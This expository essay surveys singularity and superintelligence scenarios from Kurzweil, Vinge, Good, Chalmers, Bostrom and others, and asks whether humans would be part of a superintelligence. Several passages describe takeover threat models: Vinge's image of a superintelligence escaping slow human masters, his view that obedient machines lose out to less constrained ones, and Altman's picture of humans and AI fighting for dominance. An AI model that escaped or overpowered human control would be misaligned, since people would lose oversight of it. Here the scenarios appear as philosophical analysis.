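# Kurzweil's singularity scenarios and whether superintelligence would include humans

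## What the singularity means and where humans could stand in it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than today's human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow. Its best-known forecaster is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them by 2045. Others use the word for different outcomes, such as a machine that surpasses people without including them, a population of copied brains, or a worldwide network in which people are more like cells in a body than members of a group, while sceptics expect none of these.

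Part of the disagreement is only about what words mean. Writers have used "singularity" in at least nine senses, and "superintelligence", which most of them expect to cause it, can mean a machine, an altered person or some combination of the two.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

Accounts of the singularity usually start with *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life as people knew it could not go on. The remark, which Ulam paraphrased in a single sentence, does not mention thinking machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea further back, to the historian Henry Adams,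 who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. Adams later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, soon leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep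 it under control. Later writers often omit this proviso, although controlling the machine is the only role Good left for people. Still, his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of a superintelligent machine. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", but the text usually cited is *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it, Vinge took von Neumann to have been thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence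 of the singularity, and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches".

Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out what-ifs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could do this much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from animals, and people without such minds would have to discard the models they use to think about the future. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

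### Vinge's four routes

Vinge named four ways in which science might get there:

- Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network and its users wake up together, as one superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

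Only the awake computer has no people in it. The waking network has them as components, and it is an open question whether any single user would be cleverer for it. With intimate interfaces or improved biology, the superhuman intelligence is a person, or at any rate somebody who used to be an ordinary one. (In a 2008 update, which Gizmodo summarised, Vinge added a fifth route, "Digital Gaia", in which a network of embedded microprocessors amounts to a superhuman being. That makes it three in five.)

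Vinge called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI, and thought it was very likely the easier route to superhuman intelligence. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one ought to be easier than understanding it well enough to build another from scratch. Some of his proposed projects were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of a human and a program, or local networks that make a group more effective than its members. He had also hoped that IA would be safer, but was disappointed. He thought amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", with attitudes to competition shaped by millions of years of evolution, while a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

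That disappointment is easy to overlook because the literature tends to sort hopes and fears by the route to superintelligence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that "singularity" stands for two distinct scenarios. One is artificial superintelligence, which writers often describe as a threat to human existence. The other is posthuman superintelligence, in which biology merges with technology and people usually overcome disease, ageing and hunger. The distinction is a good one, and Eden is right that people confuse the two. But neither scenario requires the outcome writers tend to give it, since an enhanced elite could treat everyone else badly and a machine with no human part could treat everyone well.

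### Three schools and a longer list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he founded, that people were mashing three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". The accelerating-change school, with Kurzweil as its chief advocate, predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating because each advance speeds up the next, and that it will follow curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, predicts that minds smarter than ours will create a future we cannot foresee, much as a weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The intelligence-explosion school, whose proponents include Good and Yudkowsky himself, predicts that smarter minds will build still smarter ones in a runaway cycle that continues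 until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends the present curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. They also assume that progress will continue at its old pace when the researchers are no longer human, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

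Even the core claims can be held separately. A person can accept that technology accelerates and still doubt that anything will ever outthink people, or expect machines to overtake people without any acceleration. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives a very simple model of the second view, formalising a sketch of Yudkowsky's. Human intelligence stays at a constant *X* while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, *Y* = *a* + *bt*. While *Y* is far below *X*, hardly anyone notices machines improving. When *Y* crosses the fairly narrow range of human intelligence, it looks to people like an explosion, even though machine intelligence is still growing at the same rate.

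Belonging to any of these schools also doesn't commit a person to a view about *who* gets smarter. Yudkowsky illustrates the intelligence explosion with people who become smarter by using brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both) and then design the next generation of interfaces. The term is now used more narrowly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions driven by better software alone, by better software and chip technology, or by software, chip technology and chip production together, and in all three AI makes the improvements.

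Three schools are in any case a simplification. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that speeds up the making of better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever means
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as the global superorganism that the systems theorist Francis Heylighen expects
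- a crisis that follows when growing interconnection makes a society more productive and less stable at once
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time

The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by "singularity", since change slows down after it. Sandberg also noted that writers mix the meanings freely, as Vinge did in his 1993 paper, and that a singularity in any of these senses could be local or global, and fast or slow.

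Few people, if any, believe in the infinite version, according to Sandberg, but it explains some of the appeal of the word "singularity". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) shows where the infinity would come from. He imagines designers who are programs running on the computers they improve, and who need two years of their own working time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Chalmers says that the known laws of physics rule this out. He uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the speed-up.

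Kurzweil's own definition is looser. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a passage from his 2005 book that describes the singularity as "a future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Such a period can begin without anyone being able to say exactly when, and several AI company executives said in 2026 that it has begun.

### What counts as a superintelligence

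The definition that most later writers build on comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, meant by the word an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among them. He left open what it is made of. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He did rule out companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do much worse than one human brain in many fields. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

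Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to include humans but doesn't require it. A person whose brain works as one with an AI qualifies if the combined system outperforms the best unaided brains in nearly every field. Vinge's network and its users would qualify only if they formed a single intellect, not just a very productive crowd. The definition also sets no minimum for the biological share of the thinking. If the brain supplied only a millionth of it, the merged system would still be a superintelligence, but whether it "includes a human" would be a matter of degree. Much of the argument between Kurzweil and his critics is about that degree.

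Chalmers, by contrast, defines superintelligence as *artificial* intelligence that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Read literally, this excludes anyone with a biological brain, however enhanced. But Chalmers does not believe in a future without people, because he thinks people could become artificial. Two people might therefore agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether superintelligence will include humans, if they define superintelligence differently.

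### Where people could end up

Chalmers saw four options for people in a world with superintelligent AI systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means that people and AI systems have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Inferiority means that they share a world in which people are the lesser party. Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves.

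Chalmers prefers integration, mostly by elimination. Isolation would blind people to progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and it could deprive human lives of significance. He grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the systems valued human happiness above everything, but he would still rather be a peer. But to keep up in the long run, he thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it and running the result on a computer.

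These options are too coarse for some of the disputes. Integration covers both being part of a superintelligence and being copied into one. A person is *part* of a superintelligence when their own thinking is some of the thinking it does, so that removing them would change what it can think. Kurzweil's merger, in which human brains and AI are joined so closely that they think as one, would be an example. *Copying* starts with a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does, which somebody then enhances. The original person may have died in the scanning or survived it, and if she survived, it is hard to see how she has become superintelligent.

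Inferiority, likewise, covers both controlling a superintelligence and being looked after by one. Good's docile machine is a case of control, because people give orders to a machine more intelligent than they are. Vinge thought this could not last. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. Chalmers agrees that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. Being looked after requires only that the machine treat people kindly. Vinge saw that the people involved might find it hard to tell this apart from control. The best he could ask for those who stayed unaltered was benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves".

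He called those people "the stay-behinds". Chalmers writes of "we", but the answer could differ from person to person. Some people could merge with AI while unenhanced people, whose biological brains are not connected to it, live alongside them as inferiors.

The table lists each view's route and the place of humans in it. The sceptics in the last row, whom Fisher and Severini call an eclectic group, share little beyond their disbelief.

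| View | Route | Date | Place of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger (Kurzweil) | Brains joined to AI | 2045 | Part of the superintelligence |
| Machine alone (Good) | Machines that design better machines | Probably before 2000 | Outside it; in control if the machine is docile |
| Several routes (Vinge) | Awake computers, networks with their users, intimate interfaces or improved biology | 2005 to 2030 | Part of it, except with awake computers |
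| Brain copies (one option in Chalmers) | Emulation of a brain, then enhancement | None; human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 | Copied into it |
| Group mind (Heylighen) | Ever closer coordination of people and technology | None; fairly soon | Components of a larger whole |
| No singularity (sceptics) | None | None | No superintelligence to join |

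## The view that humans merge with AI and become superintelligent

Kurzweil expects people to become part of a superintelligence by connecting their brains to it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls realising as an inventor in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, and seldom because engineers can't get them to work. So he began to model how quickly computers, memory and communications were improving, to design products for the world that would exist when they went on sale. His forecast of a merger extends the same models by several decades, and it depends on a general claim about why technology speeds up.

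### The law of accelerating returns

He calls this claim the law of accelerating returns and set it out in an essay of the same name (Kurzweil, 2001). The law is based on positive feedback. An evolutionary process uses the most capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage tends to arrive sooner than the one before. For example, engineers use computers to design computers, and better computers speed up the next design.

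Kurzweil counts biological evolution as a process of this kind and technology as its continuation. In *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004), a short version of the law, he wrote that "evolution created humans, humans created technology", and that people now use technology to create the next generation of it. The first steps of life took billions of years and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web went from invention to mass use in about a decade. In the 2005 book he plots such milestones on logarithmic scales, with time before the present on one axis and the wait until the next milestone on the other, and they fall close to a straight line. To address the possible objection that he had picked milestones that fit the trend, he repeated the exercise with fifteen lists from various sources and found the same trend with more scatter.

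No single technology can sustain exponential growth forever. Each method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it exhausts its potential, so its progress follows an S-curve. When engineers see a method nearing its limits, they work harder on a replacement, which begins its own S-curve. Growth stays exponential overall because a new curve takes over each time an old one flattens. On this view, Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes just one of these S-curves. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

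Growth accelerates further because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

He has answers to the obvious objections. Rabbits in Australia multiply until they run out of food and space, but he thinks technology draws on resources that are close to unlimited, namely its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings. He grants that physics limits how much computing a piece of matter can do, and doesn't expect those limits to matter much this century. He also grants that nobody can predict which project will succeed. But nobody can predict the path of a molecule in a gas either, he points out,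 and the laws of thermodynamics still describe the whole gas reliably. (This is only partly reassuring. A gas has vastly more molecules than an industry has firms, and firms copy one another.)

If Kurzweil is right, most people expect far too little, because they assume that progress will continue at its present pace. His best example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics thought the rest would take a century. The project finished within its planned fifteen years. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

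### Forty-nine machines and one brain

Kurzweil relies most on evidence from computing. For the 2001 essay, he took 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century and plotted their instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The line curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

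The machines belonged to five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, so its end doesn't worry Kurzweil.

By Kurzweil's own later figures, though, the doubling time has stopped shrinking. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts it at about sixteen months, which is longer than a year, and describes the line on the newer chart, for 1939 to 2023, as roughly straight. Even so, he reports that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005.

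To compare machines with people, Kurzweil estimates how much computing the brain does. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, and gets 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In a Q&A he published about the 2005 book, he lowered this to 10¹⁶ and mentioned estimates a hundred times lower still. These differences have a limited effect on the date he predicts. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a brain that needs ten times more computing than he supposed delays the date by just over three years.

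Kurzweil gave similar forecasts in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). The table shows when he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain, a thousand human brains, and all human brains combined.

| What $1,000 buys | 2001 essay | 2005 book | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2020 | About 2020 |
| 1,000 human brains | 2030 | 2030 | 2029 |
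| All human brains | 2049 | Mid-2040s | 2055 |

The date of 2045 comes from the same arithmetic. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the derivation from Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In his projection, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is his estimate for all living human brains combined. He doesn't call this the Singularity, because he thinks the change is not yet profound enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considers that change profound enough to call the Singularity.

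AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil's argument gives no reason for choosing the figure of a billion. If the machines built each year from the early 2030s match the whole of humanity, it is hard to see why the world would not be transformed before 2045. I see no good reply in his figures, and the objection, if anything, favours an earlier date.

Another weakness in the arithmetic suggests a later date. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows about fourteen years for them, so the doubling time would have to fall below six months. At the sixteen months he reported in 2024, they would take forty years. With spending as he assumed, the billionfold mark would arrive in the 2070s.

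### The six epochs and the road to a merged brain

Kurzweil places the merger in a history of the universe that has six epochs. Each of them uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create something new:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
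5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers.

According to Kurzweil, people are now in the fourth epoch, and the fifth will begin once a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges question people and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. Much of the epochs' appeal is that they make the merger look like the next step in a very old sequence. But each step has happened only once, so the sequence can't show that another is due, and Kurzweil needs a chain of engineering forecasts to show that.

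Kurzweil's scenario begins with cheap computing, which he has always called necessary but not sufficient. In 2001 and 2005 he expected the brain to be the best guide to the software. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, build working models of each region and reuse the methods in machines. He thought this less daunting than the brain's hundred trillion connections suggest, because its initial design has to fit into the genome, which holds only about 100 million bytes without the repetition, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Lloyd Watts had already modelled enough of the auditory system to locate and identify sounds. By 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Kurzweil expected models of all of them by the mid-2020s and human-level machines by the end of that decade.

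Kurzweil argues that once a machine reaches the human level, it will necessarily go far beyond it, because it can combine human pattern recognition with the things computers already do better. One computer can share what it has learned with billions of others, whereas a person who learns French can't download it into somebody else's head. The computer can also read and rewrite its own design.

People would merge with AI only after that. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, would travel through the brain's capillaries, exchange signals with neurons and communicate wirelessly with computers outside. In the 2024 version, this technology connects the upper ranges of the neocortex, the part most responsible for higher-order thought, to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil expects the extra layers to allow more abstract ideas as well as quicker ones. He also expects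 people to adopt the technology gradually. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he said that nobody would be handed a form asking whether they wanted to be enhanced. There would be "a million choices", some very conservative, such as nanobots that strengthen the immune system.

In Kurzweil's scenario, once a person's thinking is partly artificial, the biological share shrinks because the artificial part keeps doubling in power while the biological part stays the same. He expects the artificial part to make up most of people's thinking during the 2030s and to have expanded their minds by a factor of many millions by 2045.

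AI has advanced by a different method from the one Kurzweil emphasised in 2005. Today's leading systems learned from huge quantities of text and other data, and nobody had to scan a brain in detail to build them. In his 2024 book he credits neural networks with many layers, an old idea only roughly modelled on the brain, which became practical when computing became cheap enough. This makes his forecast for 2029 more plausible, because it no longer depends on progress in brain science, but it doesn't make the merger more plausible. He wrote in 2005 that his story depends on people's ability to understand their own intelligence and then "revise and expand it", and machines can now advance without that understanding.

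The order of events also poses a difficulty for this view. Kurzweil expects engineers to use superhuman AI to build the necessary brain interfaces. Machines would therefore be more intelligent than people for some years before anyone merged with them, and the merger would depend on how those machines behaved during that time.

### Which dates have moved

The next table compares his main forecasts across his books. The entries for 1990 and 1999 rely on his later accounts of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Those for 2026 rely on two news reports, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (in Hungarian) and Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026). A dash means that these accounts and reports give no date.

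| Forecast | 1990 | 1999 | 2005 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines match human intelligence | By 2050 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | About 2029 |
| Medicine slows or defeats ageing | – | – | 2010s | Within a decade or so | 2032 |
| Nanotechnology matures | – | – | 2020s | 2030s | – |
| Most of a person's thinking is artificial | – | – | 2030s | 2030s | – |
| Singularity | – | – | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |

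Kurzweil's two most famous dates haven't moved, but his forecasts for medicine and nanotechnology have slipped. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically. His current target is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science adds at least a year of healthy life for every year lived. Gefen found scientists intrigued by this idea but far from convinced. The delay in nanotechnology, about a decade, matters because the merger requires both AI and a way to get a great many tiny devices safely into living brains.

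Kurzweil has also changed what he predicts for 2045. In the 2005 questions and answers, he described an intimate merger with technology and then called it "just the precursor". The Singularity would come when machines redesigned themselves so quickly that unenhanced people could no longer follow. He was not entirely consistent even then, since in the book he also called the Singularity the culmination of the merger. By 2024 he used the term for the merger itself, in which people expand their brains with artificial neurons. Only the newer forecast requires people to merge with technology.

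### Why he denies that AI is a rival

Kurzweil rejects the assumption, common in fears about superintelligence, that humans and machines will be on two separate sides. He describes the present world as already a "human-machine civilization", and in 2005 he wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He argues that people design these machines, which inherit everything people know. He still argued this way in November 2026, when he was an adviser to Subsense, a brain-interface company. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that AI "did not come from Mars", and that people made it as a way of "expanding who we are". He believes that going beyond their limits is what defines humans.

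This view conflates a claim about descent with a claim about connection. Machines are human by descent because people created them. They become part of people by connection when people link their brains to them, which is what Kurzweil means when he writes that AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor. Only connection would make a superintelligence include humans in the sense most readers care about, since any AI that people build is human by descent, even one that pushes them aside. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil quotes, called the robots of the 2040s "evolutionary heirs", which suggests that they could replace humans.

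Connecting human brains to AI answers the fear that AI will become a rival, at least for those who connect. But this answer weakens as the artificial share of a person's mind grows. Someone with a million times more artificial than biological capacity could lose the biological part and hardly notice. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people will ultimately need to move their minds to something better suited to computing than neurons. That will trouble him less than it troubles others, because he takes a person to be a pattern of information.

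### What he promises unenhanced people

Some people will not want to be enhanced. Kurzweil promises that superhuman intelligences will appear to them as "devoted servants" (in 2001 he wrote "transcendent servants") and will satisfy their needs and desires using only a trivial portion of the available intellectual power. In a dialogue in the 2005 book, Molly, a woman from 2004, asks George, a machine from 2048, what happens if she wishes to remain as she is. George replies that he will be devoted to her in any event. Kurzweil notes that some people want to remain unenhanced while keeping their position at the top of the intellectual food chain, but his scenario doesn't allow both.

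Kurzweil expects that by 2100 nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence, so a billionth of it would presumably be enough to keep the promise of looking after everybody who didn't merge with AI. But the ease of looking after them wouldn't be a reason to do it. People, for example, often destroy anthills they could easily spare.

Kurzweil expects the new minds to be motivated by "great respect for their biological heritage". He wrote that "a yet more intelligent AI" would protect people from a pathological AI, but this raises the same question about the second machine. He anticipated this objection and replied that the more intelligent civilisation prevails and that the book has an overall strategy for dealing with unfriendly AI. Vinge had imagined a similar outcome, with unaltered people as masters of godlike slaves, but he presented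 it as the best they could hope for, while Kurzweil treats his version as likely.

Kurzweil has a better answer for people who would like to merge but can't afford to. He argues that new information technologies start out expensive and work badly, then become good and almost free. In 2005 he estimated that everybody else got them about ten years after the first wealthy buyers, and he expected that lag to shrink to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025. Few people would then be too poor to enhance themselves. But if the early buyers double their artificial capacity every year, even a lag of two or three years would leave them far ahead.

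### Merging so as not to be left behind

Other advocates of a merger are more frightened than hopeful. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued in 2016 that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like house cats. He proposes adding a digital layer to the brain. He says people already have one, in a sense, in their phones and computers, but the connection is too slow, especially for output, which has to go through thumbs or speech. He argues that with a much faster connection, people could keep up with AI, or at least go along with it.

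Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He thought superhuman AI was certain to come unless people destroyed themselves first. He therefore called a merger "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everybody on one team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he wrote, people may turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. The essay *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional) makes a related argument that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of human and machine. Altman has since entered the field with a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, which The Debrief describes as a direct rival to Neuralink in *Altman’s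 Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*.

Altman's idea of a merger is very broad. In 2017 he wrote that it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. These examples are closer to people losing control of their attention than to people gaining anything like a machine's abilities. He also wrote that the merger could take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", but being friends with a superintelligent chatbot wouldn't make a person superintelligent.

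The software engineer Alex Hudson replied within days, in *We're not in the merge* (2017), that Altman was assuming "the machines will want to bring us with them". This is a serious problem for the argument from conflict. AI systems strong enough to win would have little reason to accept a merger with the losing side, so people would have to merge before the machines became that strong, but Kurzweil's timetable puts the merger afterwards.

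The argument for merging out of fear is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's promise to the unenhanced. If superhuman minds will serve Molly devotedly whatever she decides, she can safely refuse to merge. But if refusing means living like a house cat or losing a war between species, she can't rely much on George's assurance, and she has much less of a choice than Kurzweil describes.

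## The view that superintelligence will be a machine with no human part

Many people who expect superintelligence think it will be a machine with no human part. They argue that engineers will eventually build software as intelligent as a person, and that its makers will be able to copy it, run it faster and redesign it, which nobody can do with a brain. They conclude that the first intellect far beyond the human range will be a machine, and that its lead over people will keep growing. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, wrote that biological brains are unlikely to be the final stage of intelligence. He thinks that if science keeps progressing, human-level machines are very likely, with superintelligence shortly afterwards.

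For some who hold this view it is a warning. Others look forward to it.

### What engineers can do to software

Being easy to copy would give machines an advantage even before they became more intelligent than people. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait for someone to finish medical school, but another copy of a program costs no more than the computer it runs on. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines only as intelligent as people would have a large advantage in any competition with them, because the machines would cost less to produce and maintain, and their owners could tailor them to a job and work them without rest.

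Software also has more room to speed up than a brain does. Circuits in an ordinary chip switch billions of times a second, millions of times faster than Kurzweil's estimate for a connection in the brain. Engineers can add processors to a computer, but the skull limits how large a brain can be.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a human brain has limited capacity, even when connected directly to a growing machine. An augmented brain could still take part in an intelligence explosion, but only its artificial part would explode, and the biological part would end up superfluous. He therefore thinks interfaces can work only for a while, until they break down or the person becomes, in effect, software. Kurzweil also predicts that the biological share will shrink, but he describes this as the person growing rather than the brain becoming superfluous.

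### The argument for an explosion

Good's idea that an ultraintelligent machine would design a still better one is only a sketch. Chalmers turned it into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an ordinary person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence.

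All three apply only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Possible obstacles include a disaster, a loss of interest and a deliberate effort at prevention. He allows centuries for the first step, and by "soon" he means within decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. The second premise requires people to build the first human-level AI by a method they can easily extend. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't make more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Emulating a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent either. A learning program can be extended, because its makers can improve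 the algorithm or train it for longer.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and within it on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first system. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the improvements never stop but total only about 21%. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

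Chalmers replies that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of mind. It is enough if one kind of system that people can build keeps improving its successors until they reach superintelligence. Philosophy can't show that this much weaker requirement is met, and measurements of how much AI now contributes to AI research are more relevant.

None of this excludes people. Chalmers defines superintelligence as artificial, but he counts a brain with computing implants as artificial, and he says that enhanced brains could start an explosion of their own. He suspects that enhancement around a biological core is "at best a first stage", because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think. The case for a machine with no human part depends on this suspicion as well as on his argument for an explosion, and somebody could accept the whole argument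 but reject the suspicion.

### A fast dog is still a dog

Whether a biological core would hold a mind back depends partly on the kind of superintelligence, and Vinge's 1993 paper distinguished two. *Weak superhumanity* is a humanlike mind that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that this is hard to define precisely. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He suggested that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

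He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the future. A person who merged with a weakly superhuman mind might plausibly keep a role in it, because it thinks as people do. Merging with a strongly superhuman mind could be more like connecting a dog's brain to a physicist's, which would add nothing to the physics.

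Vinge also rejected Good's hope for a docile machine. He wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison isn't quite fair, since humans, unlike those animals, could try to design the machine to obey. But Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would then favour the more dangerous machines.

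### Why not put the computer in the head?

Vinge nevertheless thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route to superintelligence than building an AI from scratch. Bostrom argued the opposite in *Superintelligence* (2014), at least for implants.

Bostrom begins with the risks of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection and bleeding or shift out of place, and some patients' thinking gets worse. He cites a study of Parkinson's patients in which those with deep brain implants did worse than controls on tests of verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Patients with severe disabilities may accept such risks, but healthy people would want a very large benefit in return. Benefiting them is also harder, because it requires adding a new function rather than restoring a lost one.

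Bostrom then argues that healthy people could get most of the benefits of brain implants without surgery. Nobody needs a cable in the brain to use the internet. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them.

His last and most important point is that sending more data into the brain would hardly make anyone think faster, because the rest of the brain would still have to make sense of it. Removing that bottleneck would mean upgrading almost the entire brain, and a device that could do the work of almost an entire brain would already be a human-level AI. Its makers could run it outside the body and avoid the surgery.

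Vinge had noticed part of this problem. He estimated that tapping the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but only with a vast web of precisely placed electrodes. The task would be far harder if the new connection had to work alongside the brain's existing pathways. He suggested installing the interface while the brain was developing, starting with animal embryos. That might get round Bostrom's bottleneck, since a growing brain could organise itself around the extra input, but it would not help anyone already born.

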